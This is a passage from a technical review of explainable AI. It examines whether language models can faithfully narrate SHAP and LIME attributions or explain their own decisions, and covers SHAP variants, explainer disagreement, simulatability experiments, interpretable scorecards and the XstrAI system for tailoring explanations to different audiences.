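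In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement on loan data. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on 39,239 loans with 24 features. GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then ranked the features for individual loans. The language models almost always returned the right top features when the prompt contained the correct ranking, but otherwise their rankings generally agreed poorly with it. Worked examples improved agreement for the logistic regression but not consistently for XGBoost.

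A likely reason is that a logistic regression applies the same coefficients to every applicant, so a few examples can convey the pattern. In XGBoost, the effect of income may depend on the size of the loan, and a few examples cannot show all such combinations. An approximate explainer cannot account for the low agreement without examples, because the logistic regression's coefficients give each feature's exact contribution to the score. The success with a supplied ranking is limited evidence that a language model can narrate an explanation accurately, because copying a ranked list is much easier than writing a narrative that keeps every sign and value right.

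### Asking a language model to explain itself

When a language model makes the decision itself, such as classifying a review, it can also give its own reasons, but these need testing. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a phrase such as "I think the answer is (A)" could change a model's answer, but that the model's step-by-step reasoning often failed to reflect the phrase's influence (as summarised by Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*).

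Counterfactuals offer a more direct test. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had a language model classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that its own classification would change, and finally classify the edited text. They count the explanation as faithful if the classification changes. Ten models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The table shows the share of successful edits for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three prompts:

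| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. However, a model can pass this test without any special information about itself. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would change the prediction of almost any competent classifier, so general knowledge of language is often enough.

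*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it also tests whether the edit is as small as it could be. It finds a trade-off between changing the prediction and keeping the edit minimal. Suppose a language model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. If it says that £200,000 would have been enough, that is true but of little use. If it says £35,000, that is false, and the applicant may reach that income only to be refused again. The paper reports that language models don't spontaneously predict how they would respond to their own edits, and that telling them to do so did not significantly help. Kalyvas and colleagues found that most edits stayed close to the original text, but they did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked.

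A prompt can also make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model list the words behind its decision before editing them. In 15 of 20 settings, the edits from this condition most closely matched the evidence that people had marked in the text, but they did not consistently change the classification more often. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 54% to 60%, while the share that changed the classification fell from 94% to 83%.

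### Training for faithful self-explanations

Two groups have tried to train language models to give more faithful accounts. Doi and colleagues first looked for the word in each text that most influenced the model's answer. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here *x* is the text, *x*<sub>−w</sub> is the text without the word *w*, and *ŷ* is the model's original answer. The model was then trained to name the word with the largest *I*. In other versions, it learned to blank out this word, or to replace it so that the answer would change.

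When a model with 13 billion parameters named a word to explain its answer about a short message, removing that word changed the answer in 14.0% of cases before training and 25.5% after. Removing the words that Doi and colleagues had selected for training changed the answer in only 30.4% of cases, because removing a single word is often not enough. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model named the wrong word.

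After training, the share of successful one-word replacements rose from 30.3% to 59.5% on the same messages but fell from 24.3% to 19.2% on sentence pairs. Training on one task reliably improved results on other tasks only when the model had to name words. Training in one style of explanation often helped with the other styles, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed form of answer.

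*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to train models to explain their answers faithfully. The researchers insert a word into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. In their example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the model earns a reward for mentioning the secrecy in its explanation. If the answer stays the same, the model earns a reward for leaving the word out.

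The final score is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always mentions the word, or never does, scores zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question absent from the training data. The improvement transferred less well to a different kind of influence. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B became somewhat better at mentioning a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3 8B did not. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words.

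Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this well when asked, with a correlation above 0.66, but still struggled to mention those words unprompted when explaining an answer.

Both methods need outside evidence about the model's behaviour. Doi and colleagues get it from a feature attribution method, and Cheah and colleagues run each question with and without the inserted word. So an explainer is still needed, but for training the model rather than for writing each explanation. These tests do not show whether self-explanations help people predict a model's answers or lead them to trust wrong ones.

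### 660 explanations with and without SHAP or LIME

If explainers matter, texts based on their scores should be better than texts written without them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From XAI to Stories*, using forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. They generated 660 explanations with four forecasting models, three language models and eight ways of prompting. Every prompt included the forecast, the feature values and the forecasting model's usual error. Some also included SHAP values, some LIME values, and the rest neither.

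Two judge models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table leaves out one forecasting model, SARIMAX, a classical statistical model that the researchers did not combine with SHAP or LIME:

| Quality | No explainer | With SHAP | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 4.53 | 4.57 |
| Relevance to lay readers | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.31 |
| Relevance to experts | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
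| Helpfulness | 4.38 | 4.30 | 4.31 |
| Average | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.28 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. The choice of language model affected the scores far more, with averages of 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, which may have inflated its lead.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explainers provide only modest value, but their scores could hardly have reflected the main thing an explainer adds, which is evidence of how each input affected the prediction. The accuracy instructions told judges to assess only the information in the prompt and not to penalise an explanation for omitting information that the prompt didn't contain. Suppose a language model without SHAP values writes that high consumption last week pushed the forecast up. If the prompt shows that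 consumption was high, a judge has nothing to contradict the claim that it raised the forecast. With SHAP values in the prompt, the judge could see whether that claim was wrong, so an explanation written without an explainer faces an easier test.

The helpfulness score has a different problem. It measures how well a lay reader could judge whether the forecast is close to the true value. This judgment depends mostly on the forecasting model's usual error, which every prompt included.

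The results for SARIMAX also suggest that real information about a model doesn't raise the scores. The prompt included SARIMAX's coefficients, but when no explainer was used, its explanations averaged 4.10, the lowest of the four forecasting models. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that such coefficients may be hard to put into plain words.

Lukassen and colleagues had calculated SHAP values for the same forecasts, so they could have made a better comparison by extracting the signs and ranks from the explanations written without those values and checking them against the SHAP table. That would have shown how often the language models guessed correctly. Instead, the study shows that judge models rate explanations almost equally whether or not an explainer supplied the reasons. This is a reason not to rely on such scores for faithfulness, but it is not much evidence for or against using explainers.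 The researchers note that they did not test whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

### Should language models only translate?

Geng and colleagues recommend that lenders keep formal attribution methods as the basis for explanations and use language models to put the attribution rankings into words. The main argument for this is that someone can check the text against the attribution table. Without the table, a false reason may sound as good as a true one and go unnoticed. The low agreement in the loan study and Llama's correlation of 0.01 without examples suggest that such errors would be common.

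The best reply is that the table can be wrong too. Any explanation, whoever or whatever wrote it, should be judged by whether it fits the model's behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the input. By this standard, large language models already do fairly well at finding edits that change their own answers, and training helped smaller ones mention influences they had left out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether a model also has "privileged access", meaning it can learn to describe its own internal workings better than another model could. If so, self-explanations could reveal things that an outside explainer misses.

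This reply is a good argument for developing self-explanations, but it doesn't justify asking a language model to guess the reasons for a separate credit model's predictions. The language model has no special access to the bank's decision trees and can draw only on its prompt and what it has learned about lending in general.

The lender could give the language model better evidence by letting it run the credit model. In the invented loan refusal, the language model could try a 36-month loan and report whether the estimate fell below 0.50. The applicant would learn more about what to change from this than from the SHAP table. But the reruns would serve as an explainer, and the lender would have to keep their results so that someone could check the text against them.

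## Does text that matches the explainer describe the model?

The checks described so far compare a text with an explainer's scores, so they cannot detect errors in the scores. To find such errors, someone has to test the explainer against the model and know which choices went into the explainer.

### Two SHAP results for one prediction

To compute the average prediction when only some features are known, SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other cases. Of the two main versions, the conditional one uses only values that occur together with the known ones, while the marginal one draws from all cases, whatever the known values are.

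Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that receives two features, A and B, but ignores B and predicts the value of A. A is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, and B always equals A. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to divide between the features.

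| Known features | Average prediction, conditional | Average prediction, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, knowing that B is 1 means that A must be 1 too. In the marginal version, A is still 0 half of the time. Averaging over the two possible orders gives these SHAP values for the conditional version:

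$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.25 \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.25$$

and these for the marginal version:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5) = 0.5 \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0$$

A text based on the conditional scores would state that A and B contributed equally. This would match the scores exactly, even though changing B would never change the prediction.

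Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley value meets their three conditions, but the proof applies only once someone has decided what the model "predicts" for each set of known features, so it does not settle which version to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different versions give very different results, and concluded that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the features are independent. Features such as income and savings rarely are.

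### Which version describes the model?

Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version because they think an explanation of a model should reflect what happens to the output when someone changes an input. In their example, changing B does not affect the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the marginal one as an easier approximation. In Janzing and colleagues' view, the marginal version should have been the definition. The words "SHAP value" in a prompt therefore do not identify which quantity the language model is describing.

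*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds serious faults in both versions. The marginal version has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as A = 0 with B = 1. That is harmless when the model ignores B. But a credit model that uses both age and length of credit history might have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Its training data contained no such case, so its output is more or less arbitrary, and that output goes into the explanation of a real applicant's score.

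The conditional version's scores depend on which features are listed. In the earlier two-feature example, A scored 0.175 and B scored 0.125. Suppose the lender's data also contain C, an exact copy of B. Kumar and colleagues' formulas then give 0.183 for A and 0.058 each for B and C. The model's prediction is the same for every real applicant, but B's score has fallen from about 70% of A's to about a third. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a sensitive attribute, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures.

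Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the purpose. An applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so the marginal version, which gives no credit to features the model ignores, is suitable. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the disease rather than one particular model, and may prefer the conditional version, which spreads credit over related genes. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the conditional version recovered more of those 40 than the marginal version did.

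The same paper gives a real example, in which a linear model estimated the risk of death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model but was correlated with features that were. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a stand-in for a protected attribute. But a letter telling a patient that the model had considered their body mass index would be false.

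### How near is "local"?

LIME involves a similar choice. It describes the model near one case, so its result depends on how wide a range around that case it samples. Suppose a credit model puts the risk at 0.40 for all loans of up to 36 months and at 0.60 for all longer ones. For a 48-month loan, an explainer like LIME could sample lengths from 42 to 54 months, and the result would be that length makes no difference. If it sampled lengths from 12 to 84 months, the result would be that longer loans are riskier. Both results are correct for the range they cover, but a text that reports either one without the range could mislead the applicant.

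Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every feature attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the scores. None of the prompts for narratives described earlier includes an instruction to report these assumptions.

### When explainers disagree

Explainers that make different choices can be expected to give different answers about the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing six explainers: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The data covered reoffending, credit, news articles and photographs.

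For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on some cases, meaning that their orders of importance were closer to opposite than to identical. The explainers generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.

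For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 with each other. Close agreement is weak evidence that both explainers are right. LIME and this version of SHAP switch off the same regions of the image and fit a weighted linear model to the results, so they may make the same errors.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always use more than one explainer and 21 had seen explainers disagree. One described an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. A lender could therefore produce two narratives about one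 refusal that each match their own explainer exactly but disagree on whether a feature counted for or against the refusal.

Explainers can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the example with A and B, the two versions of SHAP compute different quantities, and both do so correctly. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, which makes some disagreement unavoidable. But an applicant who reads "loan length mattered most" can't tell which quantity the sentence refers to.

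Models can also be designed so that explainers misdescribe them. Kumar and colleagues describe models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so the explanations make them look fair.

### Removing or changing the features named

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the features it names and run the model again. In the invented loan refusal, SHAP ranked loan length first and account balance second. A tester could replace the 48 months with the average length and see how far the estimate of 0.60 falls, then do the same with the balance. If loan length mattered more, replacing it should lower the estimate more. Testers usually repeat this over many cases and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

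Chen, Janizek and colleagues ran a test of this kind on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features with both versions of SHAP. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking. The estimated risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

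This result supports the marginal version, but the test's design favoured it. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal SHAP value from the score. The explainer and the test performed the same calculation, so no other ranking could have done better. The match is less exact for more complex models, but a tester still has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can favour an explainer that fills in missing features the same way.

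An accurate explanation can also fail a removal test. Suppose a model refuses a loan if the term is long or the applicant's balance is low, and an application has both problems. Changing only one of them doesn't reverse the refusal, even though the model responds to both. Doi and colleagues' test, which removed single words, has the same weakness.

Replacing one feature at a time can also create impossible inputs, with combinations of features that were absent from the training data, just as the marginal version of SHAP does. The "remove and retrain" test avoids this by training a new model without the features named in the explanation. But Krishna and colleagues point out that people who use post-hoc explainers often have no access to the underlying model, let alone the means to retrain it. The retrained model is also a different model. If features A and B are identical and the original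 model used only A, a model retrained without A will use B and predict just as well. A would then wrongly appear unimportant to the original model.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. The measure is a difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

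If a loan officer correctly predicts the model's decision on 60 of 100 new applications without explanations, and on 72 after reading explanations of earlier decisions, the gain is 12 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations misled the reader. Measuring the accuracy without explanations is essential because people can often predict a sensible model's decisions unaided.

Researchers disagree about what this measures. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness to people as separate from faithfulness. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model must make the prediction. Usefulness seems the better description, because a faithful explanation produces no gain if nobody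 understands it. An explanation can also produce a gain by giving the reader facts unrelated to how the model works, which matters a good deal in practice.

### Hong and Roth's comparison of explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth, which found a plain template more useful than fluent wording, used 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same short passage, and some questions had no answer in the passage. A language model answered the first question and explained its answer. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, then predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without.

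The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for the three models that Hong and Roth explained:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the explainer's evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
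| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most with every model. For Llama, it averaged 31 words, compared with 26 for the reasons given afterwards, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The prompts that Hong and Roth print contain the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so the judge had to learn about the passage from the explanation. In one of their examples, the second question asked when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted a date. With the model's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would have helped the judge predict the answer of any competent model.

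Any quoted sentence also reveals part of the passage. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence produced a gain of 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gain from the sentence the explainer selected. Selection therefore helped, but the selected sentence may have been more informative about the passage and not only about the model. The same problem affects the comparison with fluent rewrites, because the rewriter condensed the evidence into one sentence and may have left out details of the passage that the judge needed for the second question.

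The advantage of the template also depends on the judge. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points with the template sentence and from 1.7 to 0.6 with the fluent rewrite. The template's lead over the rewrite therefore shrank from about 15 points to about 3. The gain from step-by-step reasoning held up better, at 17.9 points.

### One model's reasoning, another model's answers

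Hong and Roth tested directly whether the reasoning describes the model that produced it. They gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answer. If the reasoning mainly revealed the habits of its own model, it should have been of little use for predicting another. The table shows the gains:

| Model to predict | With its own reasoning | With another model's reasoning |
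|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

A model's own reasoning was always the most helpful, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. On average, reasoning from another model produced about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, and only a small part was specific to the model. Hong and Roth reach the same conclusion. Most of a 24-point gain would remain if the reasoning came from the wrong model, so the gain alone is not strong evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

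Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, fits this interpretation. It used yes/no general-knowledge questions without a passage, and step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over reasons given afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points, and reasons given afterwards raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Part of the weaker judge's gain may come from answering more often, because it could apparently decline to guess. On one set of questions, its accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

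### When the predictor is a language model

A language model may be a poor substitute for a human reader in such tests because it can often do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how text classifiers would label biographies, film reviews, news and expressions of emotion. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so always giving the right label would score 50%. Language models given the label names but no examples or explanations shared many of the classifiers' mistakes and scored above 70% on several datasets.

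Explanations then added little. One explainer described what a classifier associated with dentists by listing terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. The average score was the same with both. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models could rely less on their own judgment.

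Poché and colleagues also tested a common remedy, replacing the labels with codes such as "Class_1" so that the predictor has to use the explanation. The best-scoring "explanation" revealed which label each code stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

These results suggest that a small gain may mean the predictor ignored a good explanation, while a large gain may mean the explanation revealed information about the task. Hong and Roth's gains are large, so revealed task information is the greater concern there.

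For narratives based on SHAP, the most relevant comparison with judge models found no clear benefit from adding the text. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two judge models predicted whether a model's output would be higher, lower or similar after a change in the input. They were right in 57.9% of cases with SHAP values and a text, and in 53.3% with SHAP values alone. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 60 test cases the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The judges were also not much better than always answering "higher", which would have been right 46.7% of the time.

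### People as predictors

The best-controlled experiment with human predictors is older and did not use narratives. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and whether the networks would classify a person's income as above $50,000.

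In one of the two tests, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw a case with the network's prediction and predicted its output on an edited version. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that nobody could succeed by always giving the true answer, and kept the explained examples separate from the new ones so that an explanation could not reveal the network's output.

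LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), from a baseline of about 71%. This was the only statistically significant gain among the ten combinations of explainer and dataset, and with ten comparisons, one result this strong could be due to chance. On film reviews, LIME's gain was only 1 point. An explainer that showed a similar known example improved predictions about edited cases by 9.5 points but did not improve predictions in the other test.

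The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On the income data, accuracy changed by somewhere between −2.6 and +5.3 points when an explanation was rated 5 out of 7 instead of 4. Surveys that measure only whether people find an explanation convincing, such as most of those on XAIstories, are therefore doubtful evidence of whether it helps.

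An explainer can miss words that matter to the model. In one case, a network rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words with tiny weights, which suggested that no single word mattered much. Changing three of these words (for example, "bittersweet" to "teary") turned the rating negative. A template or a language model could have put LIME's weights into words without error, and the reader would still have expected the rating to stay positive.

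In Hong and Roth's study of yes/no questions, people also predicted a "robot's" answers to follow-up questions. They too were more accurate when they had the model's own explanation. This experiment is more relevant to written explanations than the earlier one, but its texts were a language model's accounts of its own answers, not narratives based on an explainer's scores.

### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models instead?

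A lender or hospital could avoid these difficulties by not using an explainer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. As Hase and Bansal summarise, Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can directly understand its computations, and regards post-hoc explanations as approximations that may mislead. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether their application is one of them.

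If a model is interpretable, there is no need to test separately whether an explainer describes it accurately. Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that adds 12 points for a loan over 36 months and subtracts 5 for a clean credit history. Those points are the model, so a text that reports them correctly is faithful to it. A language model can reverse a sign in a scorecard as easily as in a SHAP table, but anyone with the scorecard can find the error.

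The usual objection to readable models is that opaque ones predict better, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often do. Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful features. A lender can settle this for its own records by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on new cases. For photographs or long texts, where a single pixel or word means little, a readable model of similar accuracy may not be available.

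Choosing an interpretable model also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. The social workers who found a child-welfare score confusing were looking at a linear model with more than 400 features. A poorly chosen explainer can also mislead people about a simple model, as the credit given to body mass index in a linear model shows. To benefit from interpretability, a lender has to keep the model small enough to read and base the text on its coefficients.

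The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a simplified account can still convey understanding, as idealised models do in science. The ideal gas model, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps students understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. On this view, LIME is not flawed merely because it replaces a complicated model with a straight line.

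The income data give this reply some support, since the students predicted the network's output better after seeing LIME's simplified account of it. The reply also points to a weakness in Rudin's argument, because an explanation that is wrong about some inputs, or leaves out some detail, may still be right about what a particular reader needs to know.

However, an idealisation helps only if it leaves out what does not matter for the question. Physicists know that the ideal gas model becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and they can check it against measurements. The applicant who receives a narrative does not learn where the approximation fails and cannot run the model to find out. LIME's account of the "bittersweet" review left out what was needed to predict the effect of the edit. In Janzing and colleagues' example, giving B half of the credit may be acceptable for someone who wants to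 know which facts are associated with a high prediction, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what to change.

Fleisher's reply therefore shows that a post-hoc explanation can be good enough, but tests on the model are needed to show that a particular explanation is. Those tests are imperfect and take effort. If a readable scorecard predicts defaults about as well as an opaque model, the lender has little reason to run them.

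## Do experts and lay readers need different explanations?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be inadequate for its reader, either because the reader cannot follow it or because it omits something the reader needs. A credit analyst deciding whether to rely on an estimate may need different information from an applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal.

### One refusal, written twice

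For a credit analyst, the explanation of the invented loan refusal might read as follows:

> The model estimates the risk of default at 0.60, compared with an average of 0.30 and a limit of 0.50. The SHAP values, measured relative to the average estimate, are +0.20 for loan length (48 months), +0.12 for account balance (150 euros), −0.07 for credit history (five years, clean) and +0.05 for repayments (30% of income). They do not show what the model would estimate for a shorter loan.

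The applicant might receive this:

> We refused your application because our model estimated that the risk of default was too high. The main reasons were the length of the loan and the low balance in your account. The size of the repayments compared with your income also counted slightly against you. Your credit history counted in your favour, but not enough to change the decision.

The applicant's version omits:

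- the estimate, the average and the limit, so the applicant can't tell how close the decision was
- the SHAP values, and with them the relative size of each effect
- the feature values, so they can't check whether the lender had the right figures
- the warning about shorter loans, so they may assume that a shorter loan would have been approved

The applicant's version still gives the correct direction for all four features. It mentions the repayments before the credit history, although SHAP ranked them the other way round. A checker that infers rank from the order of mention would therefore record a rank accuracy of 0.50.

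Only some of these omissions make the text easier to understand. A SHAP value means little without an explanation of what it is relative to, but anyone can understand feature values such as "48 months" and "150 euros". Leaving out the feature values saves a few words, but the applicant is the person best placed to check them and might notice, for example, that the balance was really 1,500 euros.

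### XstrAI: one record, three texts

Musicco and colleagues built XstrAI to write separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. The system stores the evidence for each prediction in a fixed record, the "ExplanationCard", which contains the prediction, the feature values, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature and rules about what a text may claim.

Three agents, which are language models with separate instructions, produce each text:

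1. The Framer plans the text for its audience, including the order of the features, the tone and any cautions.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the record and the plan.
3. The Reviewer compares the text with the record. It checks that the text invents nothing, keeps the direction and relative size of the SHAP values, describes the model's behaviour instead of making a diagnosis, gives no medical advice, and suits the audience.

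The Reviewer can send the work back to the Framer, the Narrator or both. The process ends after two revisions, even if the Reviewer still has not approved the work.

A simple list of reasons is easy for a patient to read, but in one stroke case it reversed the meaning of two features. The Narrator listed all the main features under a heading about why the model had given a positive result, although high blood pressure and gender had negative SHAP values and so had lowered the estimate. The Reviewer scored the text 2 out of 5, with feedback to separate the features that raised the estimate from those that lowered it.

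The researchers tested XstrAI on 208 cases from two datasets, on diabetes and stroke, and compared it with 11 baselines:

- two generic texts from a single prompt, one by the language model Qwen and one by Gemma
- six texts from a single prompt that named the audience, one for each combination of the two models and three audiences
- a generic text that a second language model reviewed
- a generic text that both a second language model and a set of fixed rules reviewed
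- a version of Explingo rebuilt with the same language models

XstrAI used Qwen as the writer and Gemma as the reviewer.

### What the patients' version lost

The table compares XstrAI's texts with those from the single prompts that asked for a patient's version. The accuracy scores come from a language model that extracted the information from each text. The last column gives the estimated American school grade a reader needs, based on word and sentence length.

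| Text | Value | Sign | Rank | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 17.1 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 15.7 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 | 12.1 |
| Single prompt, patient (Qwen) | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 12.8 |
| Single prompt, patient (Gemma) | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.891 | 10.4 |

The value score is zero because XstrAI deliberately omits measurements from patient texts, not because it gets them wrong. But the omission means that a patient whose record contains the wrong weight or blood sugar level cannot discover the error from the text.

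The sign score is more worrying. XstrAI's clinician texts gave the right direction for every feature, but its patient texts did so for only about 70%. The published scores don't distinguish between directions the text reversed, which would misinform patients, and directions it left unclear. Unclear directions are also a problem, because a patient may not find a direction that a language model couldn't find when told to look for it.

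Writing for patients does not have to reduce accuracy this much. With Qwen as the model for both methods, the single prompt kept 99% of the signs, and its texts were less than one grade harder to read than XstrAI's. Gemma's single-prompt texts also kept 99% of the signs and were easier to read than XstrAI's. XstrAI's patient texts still require about the reading level of the last year of American high school.

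XstrAI produced texts that sounded more like material for patients. Musicco and colleagues compared each sentence with research papers on medicine, research papers on computing and engineering, and articles from MedlinePlus, a public health website. They assigned each text to the audience whose material it most resembled. XstrAI's patient texts most resembled the MedlinePlus articles in 79% of stroke cases and 99% of diabetes cases, compared with 1% and 21% for Qwen's single-prompt texts. But the MedlinePlus articles are general information about a disease, which doesn't have to include whether a feature raised or lowered one person's estimate. A text could therefore resemble them more by being less specific about the prediction.

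### Should features that a patient can change come first?

XstrAI's lower rank score is partly intentional. Its patient texts move "actionable" features, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.62 places and move the others, such as age, down by an average of 0.31. In the texts for clinicians and data scientists, neither group moved by more than about 0.01 places. The researchers regard the change as legitimate because it prioritizes what a patient could change.

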